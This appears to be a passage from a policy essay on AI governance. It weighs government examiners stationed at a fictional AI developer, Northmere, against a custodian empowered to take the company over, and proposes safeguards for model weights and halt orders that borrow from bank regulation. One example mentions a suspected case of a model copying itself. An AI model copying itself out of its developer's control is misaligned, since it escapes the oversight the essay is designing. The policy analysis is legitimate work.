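The risk of capture is harder to compare, because the two forms are vulnerable to different parties. An examiner who hopes for a job at Northmere might overlook a small experiment, while a custodian who answers to the president might finish the whole model. Rotating examiners and barring them from jobs at the company would help, but a custodian needs the stronger safeguards of a holding mandate.

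### How a monitor could prepare a takeover

Resident examiners would also give a custodian much of the information it lacks on its first night, such as which engineers can stop the training run, where the backups are, and which AI agents the public model depends on. They could check Northmere's register of weight copies against its storage and update the lists in its resolution plan without alerting anyone, since such checks would be routine.

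Examiners could protect the weights before a takeover if the law required an examiner's approval, as well as a manager's, for any transfer of a leading model out of the company's systems. This power would be small compared with custody, but it would cover the most dangerous hours between a leak and the custodian's arrival.

The examiners' records would also help the judge. In the earlier example, a government lawyer mistook a scheduled backup for a model copying itself. An examiner who had watched the backups for a year could correct the mistake in a few minutes. If Northmere ignored a halt order, the examiner could testify that the chips were still running, which is much easier to prove than a forecast of what the model might do.

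The drawback is that employees may stop talking to an examiner who might be gathering information for a takeover. An engineer who would have mentioned a forgotten server over lunch might keep quiet if 2,000 colleagues could lose their jobs as a result. Bank regulation partly addresses this by having different agencies supervise banks and take them over. The Federal Reserve and the state supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC took over only when it failed.

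An AI law could do the same by putting the examiners in one agency and the custodian in another. The examiners would keep a sealed file of the operating details, which the custodian could open only after an official had signed the takeover order. ARI would also protect developers from being penalized solely for a truthful disclosure. Congress could apply that protection to custody. An honest report of a frightening test result might then lead to a halt, but managers would lose control only for defiance or for failing to secure the weights.
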